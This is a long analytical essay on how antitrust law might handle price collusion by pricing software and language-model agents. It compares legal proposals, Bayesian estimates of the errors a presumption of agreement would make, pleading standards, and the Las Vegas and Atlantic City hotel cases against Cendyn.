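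To find a workable rule, Harrington suggests running learning programs in simulated markets and looking for features that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive. Researchers would then ban those features in the simulation and check that high prices become rarer without distorting competitive ones. He expects this to work because the useful features of pricing software seem distinct from the harmful ones. A firm can estimate demand, react quickly to a shortage or personalize its prices without trying to influence what its rival will charge. Personalized prices may even hinder collusion, because rivals cannot easily monitor them. Harrington accepts that if the useful and harmful features cannot be separated, a ban will either catch very little or discourage competition.

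More recent experiments suggest that separation is harder. A ban on reward and punishment would not cover the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied, whose high prices did not depend on punishment, or the UCB programs, which ignored rivals' prices. But Bichler and colleagues also found that language-model agents priced more competitively when they received less detail and changed prices less often. Regulators may therefore find it more practical to regulate how firms deploy agents, based on the prices each set-up produces in tests, than to search every program for a collusive strategy.

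Another difficulty for Harrington's ban is that a learning program may have changed since it set the prices that made investigators suspicious. Harrington suggests that firms could have their software periodically test itself for prohibited behaviour, which would also help managers know whether they are complying.

### Treating the algorithm as the agreement

Sethi reaches a similar result without a new statute. In this account, courts tolerate tacit collusion because they cannot reliably distinguish it from competition and have no sensible way to stop it. Ordering firms to hide their prices from each other would also hide them from customers, and courts are poorly equipped to set prices themselves. Sethi argues that neither reason applies to software, because experts can test a program and a court can order the firm to change or delete it.

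Courts already recognise what Sethi calls tacit agreements, in which firms coordinate through an avoidable act short of exchanging promises. In *United States v. Foley*, an estate agent told competitors at a private dinner that he was raising his commission from 6 to 7 per cent and did not care what they did. Several followed. In another case, airlines announced future fares through a shared database and postponed the increases until rivals matched them. Sethi would treat adopting a collusive algorithm as the same kind of act. However, the estate agent and the airlines sent information to their competitors, whereas a seller that buys a program which learns from public prices sends only those prices. Sethi is therefore extending the law further than calling them all "tacit agreements" suggests.

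Under the proposal, customers would first have to prove that an algorithm relies on collusive logic. The burden would then move to the sellers, who could argue that the algorithm also has benefits, such as a faster response to changing demand. The customers could reply that a less harmful program would provide the same benefits. Sethi expects the sellers to lose this exchange in most cases. A court could follow these steps without finding that managers had secretly agreed, but it would need reliable tests and would have to accept a much wider definition of "agreement".

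Sethi proposes a different test for each type of software:

- **Fixed rules:** experts read the code. Sethi regards a rule that sets a price at 0.998 times the rival's as plainly collusive.
- **Learning programs:** experts run a copy, simulate a price cut by a rival and see whether the program punishes it.
- **A shared vendor:** economists check whether its subscribers' prices rise as more of the market signs up, after allowing for costs and other influences. Harrington developed this test.

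The test for learning programs is the least convincing. Sethi calls a policy unambiguous if it consistently punishes competition, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same apparent punishment when they forced a rival's price *up*. The code of a fixed rule is easier to read, but a shop that always charges slightly less than its competitor may simply be competing. The vendor test uses market evidence and does not require interpreting a program's strategy. But a vendor with more subscribers also has more data, so prices could change because its forecasts have improved.

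Sethi's suggested remedies have similar problems. Preventing learning programs from using rivals' past prices would not have lowered the UCB programs' prices. Training a program with a penalty for collusive behaviour would require regulators to distinguish a price increase that invites a rival to follow from one that tests what customers will pay. Schwartz (2026) considers this unrealistic in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*.

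### Programs that collude by accident

Schwartz writes about much simpler software. In 2011, two sellers on Amazon offered the same book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first. Each time both programs updated, the prices rose by almost 27 per cent (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). With one update a day, a $100 book would pass $23 million in 52 days. One of the sellers did reach that price before anyone intervened.

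Nobody was likely to pay $23 million for the book, so this mistake did little harm. But most such programs let the seller set a maximum price. With a limit of $140, for example, both prices would have risen to about that level and stayed there, and the owners might not have noticed. Schwartz calls programs like these "gullible" because they follow a competitor's price without checking whether a lower one would earn more. A more advanced program can exploit them even if its owner doesn't plan to. If every rival copies its price, the advanced program loses customers only when they stop buying altogether, so it learns to price like a monopolist. In 2015, sellers used software that tracked competitors' prices for about a third of Amazon's 1,600 best-selling items.

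These cases are hard to reach under existing law because there may be neither an agreement nor an intention to collude. Some lawyers look to section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. Harrington thinks the FTC could use it against collusive pricing programs, much as it has pursued firms that invited a competitor to collude and got no reply. Schwartz doubts that it would cover accidental collusion. In a 1984 petrol additives case, an appeals court held that without even a tacit agreement, the FTC needed some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. A small shop that switches on a marketplace's standard pricing tool has an ordinary business reason.

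The FTC's case against Amazon is stronger on this point because the agency alleges intent. According to the complaint, a secret Amazon program called Project Nessie predicted when other shops were likely to follow a price increase and raised Amazon's prices at those times, earning the company more than $1 billion. A court allowed the claim to proceed in September 2024. Only the FTC can sue under section 5, so customers seeking compensation would need another legal basis.

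Schwartz instead proposes a duty of care, modelled on the emerging duty to protect software against hackers. Firms that use pricing programs, and marketplaces that supply them, would have to make sure the programs were not unreasonably prone to follow prices above the competitive level. Congress would probably have to create the duty. Schwartz would leave enforcement to the FTC, which could start with large suppliers such as Amazon and Walmart rather than pursue thousands of small shops.

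This approach avoids the false presumption, because the firm is liable for carelessness that actually occurred. It would also make *res ipsa loquitur* more relevant, because a program following a rival to an absurd price is good evidence that someone failed to check it. But Schwartz assumes that somewhat more sophisticated programs are much less likely to collude. The language-model experiments cast doubt on this, because GPT-4 agents do far more analysis than a price-matching rule and still reached high prices. A badly drafted duty could lead shops to replace software that colludes by accident with software that colludes more effectively.

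### Responsibility without a guilty mind

Another option is to judge AI programs by objective standards instead of looking for intent in the machine, as Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). A court could treat a program as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Ayres and Balkin argue that a firm should not escape a duty by replacing a human agent with software. For pricing, this approach would settle the argument about whether a program can mean to raise prices. It would not establish an agreement under section 1, because two firms can each foresee high prices without agreeing on them.

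California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the claimant still has to prove every element of the case. The Southtown managers would lose the excuse that their programs acted on their own, but they could still argue that there was no agreement.

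The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to a December 2026 report in *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy. This would change liability explicitly, without presuming a conspiracy. For pricing, Congress would still have to decide whether an overcharge counts as such an action, and how the developer should share the cost with the seller that chose the model and wrote its instructions.

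### The case for keeping the existing law

The US Justice Department holds that the current offence covers the cases that deserve punishment. In his May 2026 speech, Glad said that competitors who agree to eliminate competition break the law whether they use a hotel suite or a language model. He described a shared pricing vendor as the hub of a wheel, its contracts with individual firms as the spokes, and an agreement among those firms as the rim. Prosecutors must still prove that agreement. A law-firm summary published by Mondaq understood him to mean that algorithmic cases carry the same evidentiary burdens as traditional cartel cases.

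Glad also suggested that informants could uncover hidden agreements without moving the burden. Engineers, data scientists and account managers may all know how a pricing tool works, so an algorithmic cartel has more potential informants than one run by a few executives. In January 2026, the department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, in a case about online car auctions. This approach works well for prosecutors in cases like Northtown, but it is less useful to customers who sue on their own and doesn't help those in Southtown.

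The US Department of Justice argued in a civil court brief that judges could infer collusion early in a lawsuit from an algorithm's collection of several companies' sensitive pricing data, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Doubles Down on Algorithmic Collusion*. The department's confidence about criminal law is largely untested. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* reports that a 2015 prosecution involving pricing algorithms ended in a plea deal, and that the department considered criminal charges over rental housing software before choosing a civil case.

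The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp also thinks existing law covers much of this conduct. Section 1 requires an agreement, but not necessarily one between competitors. If landlords send their data to a vendor and receive market information back, they have agreed to exchange information, which is often lawful. If each of them also commits to charging the vendor's recommended rent, he regards the arrangement as a price-fixing conspiracy, even if the landlords never speak to each other. He therefore thinks a federal appeals court was wrong to find no unlawful agreement among hotels that usually followed a shared program's recommendations but were not required to.

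Glad's and Hovenkamp's arguments are persuasive for shared vendors, where people sign contracts, hand over data and decide whether to follow the advice. The arguments do not resolve cases where separate programs learn from public prices. Hovenkamp writes that liability "depends on what the human participants agreed to do", and the human participants in Southtown made no agreement.

Existing remedies may also solve only part of the vendor problem. The department's settlement with RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, requires the company to use rental data at least twelve months old and to report rents only at state level or more broadly. Sethi, drawing on later work by Harrington, argues that a vendor can raise prices for a whole market without pooling confidential data. It can recommend small increases to all its clients at once, watch each client's sales, and stop when profits no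 longer rise. If that is right, a rule that covers only data-sharing will miss vendors whose software is designed to maximize their clients' joint profit.

### Would machines face a stricter standard than people?

Many of these proposals would bar software from doing what a human manager may lawfully do. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" to see whether a practice was new. If Bob may watch a competitor's prices and match them, it seems unfair to punish a shop for using software to do the same. Critics of regulation add that a tool shouldn't be banned because competitors use it to watch each other's prices, just as binoculars wouldn't be banned if two petrol station owners used them to read each other's signs.

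Sethi replies that binoculars only help an owner see a price, whereas a pricing program contains the rule for responding to it. In Sethi's view, a court can examine that rule but not a manager's thoughts. This answers the complaint only if the examination gives reliable results, and experts still dispute how to interpret the results for learning programs.

Schwartz's answer rests on the firm's decision to use a program, so it does not require reading the program's strategy. A person copying a competitor would have the common sense not to raise the price of a $100 book to $23 million. A program has no such check unless someone builds one in, so using one creates a risk that the firm can reasonably be expected to manage. The argument is strong for absurd prices but weaker for a price 20 per cent above the competitive level, which Bob might have matched too.

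The complaint is strongest against a presumption of agreement. A manager who checks a rival's website every morning and matches its prices is acting lawfully, and it would be strange to presume that she had joined a conspiracy because she bought software to do the same thing. A duty to test the software does not accuse her of wrongdoing. Drivers have to meet requirements that pedestrians do not because cars can do more damage, and automation similarly increases the damage that price-following can do. As Sethi notes, petrol station owners once had to drive around town to read their rivals' signs and climb a ladder to change their own. Software can do both within milliseconds, which may keep prices high in markets where people would have failed to coordinate.

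## Estimating the mistakes a presumption would make

Any presumption of agreement broad enough to help customers in Northtown will also apply to some sellers like those in Southtown. A legislature can estimate how many before it passes the law, using the arithmetic doctors use to decide how far to trust a medical test. Finding the right numbers for the calculation is much harder. All the figures in the following example are invented.

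### A thousand markets

Suppose software sets prices in 1,000 markets. In 100 of them, the sellers have agreed to keep prices high. The other 900 have no agreement and, for simplicity, count as independent, although some may involve tacit collusion. Parallel high prices appear in 90 per cent of the markets with an agreement and 40 per cent of the independent ones, where costs may have risen or the programs may have reached high prices on their own.

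If parallel high prices trigger the presumption, it applies in 90 coordinated markets and 360 independent ones, so only 20 per cent of the 450 markets are coordinated. Without a presumption, customers with no other evidence would lose in all 450, because an agreement is less likely than not. Under a presumption that also shifts the burden of persuasion, they win unless the sellers prove there was no agreement.

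The result then depends on how well sellers can defend themselves. Suppose they have detailed logs and reliable tests, so that independent sellers rebut the presumption 90 per cent of the time and coordinated sellers 20 per cent of the time. Sellers then lose in 72 coordinated markets and 36 independent ones. If the records are poor and nobody can explain what the software did, independent sellers might succeed only 30 per cent of the time and coordinated sellers 5 per cent. Sellers then lose in about 86 coordinated markets and 252 independent ones. With poor records, customers therefore win about 14 more cases that they should win and 216 more that they should lose.

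A narrower presumption would require proof that the sellers fed nonpublic competitor data into a shared pricing system. Suppose sellers do this in 60 per cent of coordinated markets and 5 per cent of independent ones. The presumption would then apply in only 105 markets, 57 per cent of them coordinated. With good rebuttal evidence, sellers would lose in 48 coordinated markets and, on average, 4.5 independent ones.

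| Trigger | Rebuttal evidence | Coordinated markets where sellers lose | Independent markets where sellers lose | Share of findings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel high prices | Good | 72 | 36 | 67% |
| Parallel high prices | Poor | 85.5 | 252 | 25% |
| Shared private data | Good | 48 | 4.5 | 91% |
| Shared private data | Poor | 57 | 31.5 | 64% |

How well a presumption works therefore depends on its trigger and the available rebuttal evidence. The narrow trigger produces far fewer mistaken findings, but it misses 40 of the 100 coordinated markets from the start, including any where the managers coordinated in person. It might miss more over time, because a statute aimed at shared data would give cartels a reason to stop sharing it. Similarly, Chassang and Ortner (2022) note in *Regulating Collusion* that as courts came to look for evidence of communication, some firms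 began to signal their plans to competitors in public calls with investors.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The example uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow with odds instead of percentages. With 100 coordinated markets and 900 independent ones, the odds of coordination are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two:

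odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Parallel high prices have a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25, which raises the odds of an agreement from 1:9 to 1:4, or a probability of 20 per cent. Shared private data has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, which raises the same starting odds to 4:3, or 57 per cent. From those starting odds, evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 9 to make an agreement more likely than not.

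A failed rebuttal is also evidence of coordination. When the records are good, 80 per cent of coordinated sellers fail to rebut the presumption but only 10 per cent of independent sellers do, so failure has a likelihood ratio of 8. When the records are poor, 95 per cent of coordinated sellers and 70 per cent of independent sellers fail, so the ratio is about 1.4. A court learns very little from a seller's failure to explain its prices if most independent sellers would fail too. The same calculation applies to expert evidence, such as an interpretability report on what drove a model's decision.

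Each new ratio must account for the evidence already considered. The table assumes that sellers who shared data can rebut the presumption as easily as those who did not. Sellers who shared data would probably find it harder, and if so, the narrow trigger would lead to more than 4.5 mistaken findings.

People who focus on the strength of the evidence often forget the starting odds. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) imagines a court that hears 100 cases about harmful acts and 100 about harmless ones. One kind of evidence appears in 10 per cent of the harmful cases and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Of the 15 cases with this evidence, 10 involve harmful acts, so the probability of harm is two-thirds. If the court hears only 20 harmful cases but still 100 harmless ones, the evidence appears in 2 harmful cases and 5 harmless ones, and the probability falls to two-sevenths. Under the preponderance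 standard, the defendant should lose in the first situation and win in the second, although the evidence is identical.

*An Enquiry Meet for the Case* (Salop, 2017) uses this reasoning to decide how hard a presumption should be to rebut. If a type of conduct is twice as likely to harm competition as to help it, a defendant needs evidence favouring it by more than 2 to 1 to bring the probability of harm below half. By this measure, parallel high prices in the example justify no presumption, because the odds still favour the sellers by 4 to 1. Shared private data justifies a weak presumption, which sellers should be able to rebut with evidence favouring them by slightly more than 4 to 3.

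### Which mistake is worse?

Economists call a finding against an innocent defendant a false positive and a failure to catch a guilty one a false negative. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) applies the same terms to audits of pricing algorithms, so a competitive algorithm that fails its audit is a false positive.

The choice between the two triggers depends partly on how bad it is to miss a coordinated market compared with punishing an independent one (a false positive). With good rebuttal evidence, the price trigger catches 24 more coordinated markets than the data trigger but adds 31.5 false positives, so it is the better choice only if a miss is at least 1.3 times as bad as a false positive. With poor rebuttal evidence, it catches 28.5 more coordinated markets but adds 220.5 false positives, so a miss would have to be almost eight times as bad.

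American antitrust law has often treated false positives as the worse mistake. *Probability, Presumptions and Evidentiary Burdens in Antitrust Analysis* (2021) describes how critics who thought the law deterred too much helped make it more permissive from the 1970s onwards. They relied heavily on the assumption that false positives last longer and do far more harm than false negatives. In a passage that Salop quotes, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that mistaken inferences "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect".

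The Court was discussing firms accused of cutting prices to drive out competitors. Wrongly condemning such a firm punishes low prices, which customers want. The sellers in the example are under suspicion because their prices are high, so the warning applies less directly to them, but it still applies to the useful things their software does, such as responding quickly to a shortage. The harm from a missed cartel also varies between markets. If new sellers can enter easily, high prices may soon attract competition, but if they can't, customers may overpay for years.

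### How the law changes behaviour

Kaplow argues that the probability of guilt is the wrong basis for setting a burden of proof. Doctors do not use a single threshold of 50 per cent for every treatment. A vaccination can be worthwhile for someone with less than a one in a thousand chance of catching the disease, while a dangerous experimental treatment may be a bad choice even for a patient who has a 90 per cent chance of dying without it. Kaplow would set the burden according to its effects on what people do before they ever reach a court. Making liability easier to prove has a benefit and a cost:

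deterrence benefit = harmful acts prevented × (harm to others − gain to the person acting)

chilling cost = harmless acts given up × gain to the person acting

In one of his examples, a lower standard of proof raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act, or about 105 on average. If the act does 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 each time someone gives it up. Because courts sometimes punish the wrong person, the expected penalty for a harmless act also rises, from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 each time someone gives up a harmless act. With these figures, the change could discourage 17 harmless acts for each harmful one it prevents and still do more good than harm. If the harmful act did less harm, or innocent people faced heavier penalties, the result could easily be the opposite.

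Kaplow suggests that different firms may earn similar profits from price-fixing, so the share of firms deterred would jump from almost none to almost all as the expected penalty rose past that profit. A presumption could therefore have a large effect in Northtown or hardly any, depending on how close existing penalties are to that level.

Southtown is harder to fit into this framework because its managers did nothing unlawful but their customers still overpaid. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) studies how firms with correlated algorithms can compete less without communicating. Customers might benefit if fear of a presumption led such firms to change their software. But the firms would not know from the presumption which software to avoid, so they might just as easily give up a useful program or switch to a worse one.

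Under Kaplow's approach, the share of correct findings is also a poor measure of success. Suppose the price trigger, with good rebuttal evidence, deters 80 of the 100 cartels and those markets become independent. Sellers now lose in about 14 coordinated markets and 39 independent ones. The share of mistaken findings has risen from a third to almost three-quarters, even though the law has eliminated most of the cartels. Conversely, if every firm colluded and courts chose whom to punish at random, every finding would be correct.

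According to Chassang and Ortner, judges and juries ask whether a particular defendant is probably guilty, whereas in economic models of incentives the penalty depends on the likelihood ratio. In those models, it can make sense to punish suspicious behaviour even if the threat of punishment means that almost nobody is guilty. Chassang and Ortner translate the legal standards into approximate minimum odds of guilt: 1 to 1 for a preponderance of the evidence, 2 to 1 for clear and convincing evidence, and 10 to 1 for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. They think courts in civil antitrust cases demand something closer to 2 to 1 in practice.

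A court that insists on such odds cannot deter all collusion, because if nobody colluded, it would never be convinced that anyone had. Chassang and Ortner suggest that enforcement may therefore move in cycles, in which weak enforcement leads to more violations, stricter enforcement then reduces them, and enforcement weakens again. They see an advantage in these cycles, because a law that deters everybody prevents anyone from finding out whether it is still necessary.

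A presumption takes part of this judgment away from the court. With the price trigger and poor rebuttal evidence, the odds that the sellers had an agreement are only about 1 to 3 when they lose, and a judge who knew this would still have to rule against them. Kaplow's theory might justify the rule if the rule prevented enough harm. But the legislature would need good evidence about deterrence to defend punishing sellers who are probably innocent.

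### Useful software, settlements and legal costs

Sellers who fear a presumption may stop using pricing software, including programs that reduce costs or match prices more closely to demand. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Rebuttable Structural Presumptions Improve Merger Review* (2024) answers a similar concern in merger law by arguing that merging firms know far more about their market than the authorities do, and that a rebuttable presumption lets efficient firms prove that their merger is beneficial. This works best when the firms hold the relevant evidence. Merging firms have business plans and cost estimates, but two sellers who never spoke to each other have little evidence to prove it.

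A better answer is to choose a trigger for the presumption that sellers can avoid without giving up the software. A shop cannot be sure that its prices will never move in parallel with a competitor's, but it can refuse to send private data to a shared vendor or to use a system that pools such data. Its forecasts might be somewhat less accurate, but that is a smaller loss than going back to setting every price by hand.

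The number of mistaken findings also understates the burden on innocent sellers. The price trigger applies in 360 independent markets, and sellers in all of them may have to pay for a defence, even if most eventually win. Some will settle instead. Suppose a seller faces $1 million in damages, which the court would triple, and a trial would cost another $1 million. With good rebuttal evidence, an independent seller has a 10 per cent chance of losing, so it would pay up to $1.3 million to avoid the trial (10 per cent of $3 million, plus the legal costs). A coordinated seller with an 80 per cent chance of losing would pay up to $3.4 million.

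With poor rebuttal evidence, those amounts rise to $3.1 million and $3.85 million. Innocent sellers pay more, and the law deters collusion less, because a seller that is sued now saves at most $0.75 million by having stayed honest, compared with $2.1 million before.

According to Chassang and Ortner, concern about frivolous lawsuits and their costs was an important reason the Supreme Court made antitrust complaints harder to bring in 2007. In Kaplow's analysis of private lawsuits, an easier standard of proof encourages more customers to sue, which deters more harmful conduct but also chills more harmless conduct. Which effect is larger depends on whether the additional claims are mostly valid. Legislatures can also influence the number of lawsuits without changing the standard of proof, for example by changing the damages or the rules about who pays the legal fees.

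In the example, the narrow trigger cuts the number of independent markets exposed to a lawsuit from 360 to 45, which does more to limit unfair settlements than any improvement in the rebuttal rules. A legislature could also reduce the penalty when liability rests on a presumption. Chassang and Ortner suggest that regulators could impose smaller, more frequent penalties on weaker proof. They cite research finding that frequent moderate penalties change behaviour more than rare severe ones, although they consider it an open question whether this is true of firms.

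Existing penalties may also be milder than they look. Chassang and Ortner cite the legal scholar Robert Lande, who argues that triple damages are worth only about as much as the original harm, partly because courts rarely add interest for the period before judgment. If many cartels also escape detection, colluding may still be profitable. This is a stronger reason to make guilty firms easier to catch, but it doesn't justify a trigger that mostly catches innocent firms.

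### The numbers that nobody has measured

Nobody knows how many markets are coordinated. If the true figure were 10 in 1,000 instead of 100, only 2 per cent of the markets caught by the price trigger and 11 per cent of those caught by the data trigger would be coordinated. If it were 500 in 1,000, the figures would be 69 and 92 per cent. Whether a trigger is reasonable could therefore depend on how common coordination is in a given economy.

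Studies of detected cartels do not provide this number. Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, review estimates of the annual probability of detection in the United States and Europe, which range from about 10 to 23 per cent, and calculate 18 to 31 per cent for Peru. They infer the probability from how long detected cartels lasted, so an average life of four years implies 25 per cent a year. They treat the result as an upper limit because undetected cartels are missing from the data.

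Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration...*, explain that such estimates measure how often cartels end for any reason, including collapse without intervention by the authorities. The estimates cannot establish what proportion of cartels escape detection, and they concede that "we know little about how many cartels there are".

Finland is a rare exception because cartels there were legal until the early 1990s and could register with the government. The American Economic Association describes a study of more than 900 registered cartels, which estimated that over 90 per cent of Finnish manufacturing firms belonged to a cartel at the end of the 1980s. This suggests that collusion can become very common when the law permits it, but the estimate cannot be applied to a country where price-fixing is a crime.

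The probabilities attached to each trigger are also guesses. The laboratory results vary too much with the set-up to establish how often agents in real markets reach high prices without an agreement. Nobody has measured how often independent firms share private data through a vendor, or how often honest and dishonest sellers could rebut a presumption. Nobody knows how many sellers would respond to a presumption by giving up collusion or useful software. Chassang and Ortner suggest anonymous surveys of executives about how they weigh the risks of colluding. Kaplow admits that the quantities his theory requires will often be hard to measure.

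A legislature can still make some choices without these numbers. If shared private data is a much stronger sign of agreement than parallel prices, it is the more accurate trigger however many cartels there are. Failing a statistical test that competitive firms are almost certain to pass would be an even better trigger. The legislature can also improve the rebuttal evidence by requiring firms to keep records before any dispute begins.

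To find a presumption's mistakes, researchers would have to study the cases that customers settled, dropped or never filed, as well as those that went to trial. Trial results alone could mislead them. Kaplow points out that if both sides could predict every verdict, customers would drop their weak cases and defendants would lose every trial, even though the law treated everyone as before.

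## Judging a complaint under federal law

Congress has not enacted a presumption of agreement for pricing software, so customers who sue under section 1 must first persuade a judge that their complaint is worth investigating. They have to rely on public information, such as prices, industry magazines and the vendor's advertising. Two federal appeals courts have considered complaints about the same vendor's hotel software and reached opposite results.

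### What makes an agreement plausible

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers sued the regional companies created by the break-up of AT&T's monopoly. They alleged that the companies had agreed to obstruct new competitors and stay out of each other's territories. They inferred this agreement mainly from the fact that all the companies had behaved this way. They also quoted a chief executive who had told a newspaper that competing in a neighbour's territory might make quick money but would not be right.

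The U.S. Supreme Court found this insufficient. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and former monopolists might stay in their own territories simply because they hoped neighbouring companies would do the same. In the same article, the chief executive had also given an ordinary reason to stay out of the business, which was that it would not be sustainable.

Claimants therefore need more than parallel conduct or a bare statement that the defendants conspired. They need enough facts "to raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence" of an illegal agreement, as the Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). The judge must assume that the alleged facts are true and read them in the claimants' favour. The agreement must be plausible but need not be probable. A judge who thinks express coordination is 40 per cent likely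 would have to rule against the booksellers' customers at trial, but could still let their complaint proceed.

### How a later test creeps into the complaint stage

*Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) set a harder test for summary judgment. American television makers had accused Japanese rivals of conspiring to drive them out of business by selling televisions at very low prices. After years of discovery, the Supreme Court held that the American firms could reach a trial only with evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the Japanese firms had acted independently. The Court doubted the alleged conspiracy because the Japanese firms would have had to bear two decades of losses with little hope of recovering them. The warning about mistaken inferences that Salop quotes comes from this opinion.

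*Matsushita* does not require claimants to disprove every innocent explanation, but they lose if their evidence fits independent action as well as it fits a conspiracy. This standard is reasonable once claimants have seen the defendants' records. At the complaint stage, it would require them to rule out explanations that depend on documents only the defendants have.

Some trial judges have required complaints to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. In *Anderson News v. American Media*, a magazine wholesaler announced a surcharge of seven cents a copy and then lost most of its supplies. It alleged that publishers and distributors had conspired to cut it off. The trial judge dismissed the complaint because each company had its own good reason to refuse the surcharge. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed the decision in 2012 because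 a complaint does not have to rule out independent action. The Fourth Circuit gave trial judges a similar warning in 2015, in a case about safety technology for table saws.

Appeals courts have blurred the line too. In *Century Aluminum* (2013), a securities case, the Ninth Circuit required claimants to allege facts tending to exclude the defendant's innocent explanation when it fits the facts as well as their own. That is almost the wording of *Matsushita*. The requirement matters considerably for customers who suspect pricing software, because tacit collusion between independent programs nearly always fits the public facts.

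### Plus factors

Besides parallel conduct, claimants allege plus factors, circumstances that make an agreement more likely. The Third Circuit recognises at least three kinds: a motive to fix prices, actions against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. An action counts as against a firm's interest if it would be irrational in a competitive market.

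In a market with few sellers, a motive and an apparent sacrifice prove little, because both also appear in tacit collusion. The court had given such evidence little weight for this reason in *Valspar v. DuPont* (2017), a case about makers of a white pigment. Signs of contact between the firms are more useful, because tacit collusion does not require contact. The legal scholar William Kovacic and colleagues, whom the court cites, call the passing of information between competitors a "super plus factor".

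Relying on plus factors can also lead judges to apply the stricter test to complaints. *Valspar* was a summary judgment case, and so were several of the other decisions from which the court took its list. A judge who checks a complaint against that list may expect the kind of detail that the claimants in those cases had found in discovery.

### The wheel and its rim

Glad's comparison of a pricing conspiracy to a wheel is standard in antitrust law. The vendor is the hub, and the rim is an agreement among the rivals themselves. Without that agreement, there are only the rivals' separate contracts with the vendor.

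Rivals can form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, meaning an agreement among themselves, without talking to each other. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make other cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. He put all eight names on every letter, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court allowed the trial court to infer an agreement from the distributors' response, without proof that they had discussed it.

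A rim also affects how strictly a court judges the arrangement. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal *per se*, meaning the court does not ask whether it did any good. Courts assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The rule of reason requires far more evidence about the market, so customers have a strong incentive to allege a rim.

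### Las Vegas: separate contracts with one vendor

Guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels sued several hotel operators and Cendyn, a technology company. Cendyn's GuestRev program uses a hotel's own prices and bookings to recommend room rates at least once a day. A related tool, RevCaster, collects competitors' public prices. The guests cited Cendyn's marketing claim that users accepted GuestRev's recommendations 90 per cent of the time. The hotels had adopted the software at different times from 2004 onwards.

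The guests alleged both that the hotels had agreed with each other to use the software and follow its advice, and that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices. A Nevada federal court dismissed the claims in two orders, as described in Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). The guests then dropped their appeal on the first claim, so the Ninth Circuit had to decide only whether the licences were lawful. It upheld the dismissal in August 2025.

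Judge Bea, who wrote the opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), accepted that a licence is an agreement. But section 1 also requires the agreement to restrain trade in the relevant market, here the rental of hotel rooms on the Strip. Cendyn did not compete in that market or supply anything that goes into a hotel room. Bea compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, whose advice can affect a hotel's profits without making the adviser part of the hotel trade. The licences therefore looked like ordinary sales contracts.

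The licences did not reduce the hotels' incentive to compete either. Bea imagined a research firm that tells many hotels that their guests like to sleep late. All of them might start charging for a later check-out, but each would still gain by offering a better deal than its neighbours. The licences also left the hotels free to set their own prices. Staff needed special permission in the software to override a recommendation, but hotels did not have to follow the recommendations, and a hotel might accept most of them because it trusted them.

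The guests argued that the court should consider the licences together. Bea replied that a set of contracts does not restrain competition if none of them does so individually. He also rejected the argument that high prices after the hotels signed the licences were enough to require a full investigation. By that logic, a hotel that hired a painter and later raised its rates might have to defend its pricing in court.

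Bea noted that the analysis might change if Cendyn shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, but the guests had not alleged that it did. He did not decide whether a firm may give a vendor binding control over its prices. He also noted that if the hotels had agreed with each other to follow the recommendations, the fact that the recommendations were optional would not be a defense.

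The comparison with a research firm is convincing for a vendor that advises each hotel separately, but less so for one that tries to raise prices across all its clients. Harrington thinks a vendor could do this even without pooling confidential data. A hotel that expects its neighbours to receive and follow similar advice has less reason to undercut them. The court did not have to consider this, because the guests had given up the claim that the hotels acted together.

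### Atlantic City: a shared pool of private data

Guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey, sued Cendyn and several operators over the same family of products. Their complaint covered a period starting in June 2018, and they kept the claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. They alleged that the software continuously collected each hotel's current, nonpublic prices and occupancy, processed them together with the same data from its competitors, and used the result to recommend rates to all of them. Each hotel allegedly knew this and knew that the others did too.

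The guests also alleged that the software loaded its recommended rates directly into the hotels' booking systems. Cendyn allegedly told hotels to override the rates only in cases of need and extreme circumstances, and scored hotels on how often they overrode them. According to the guests, the hotels accepted the recommendations 90 per cent of the time.

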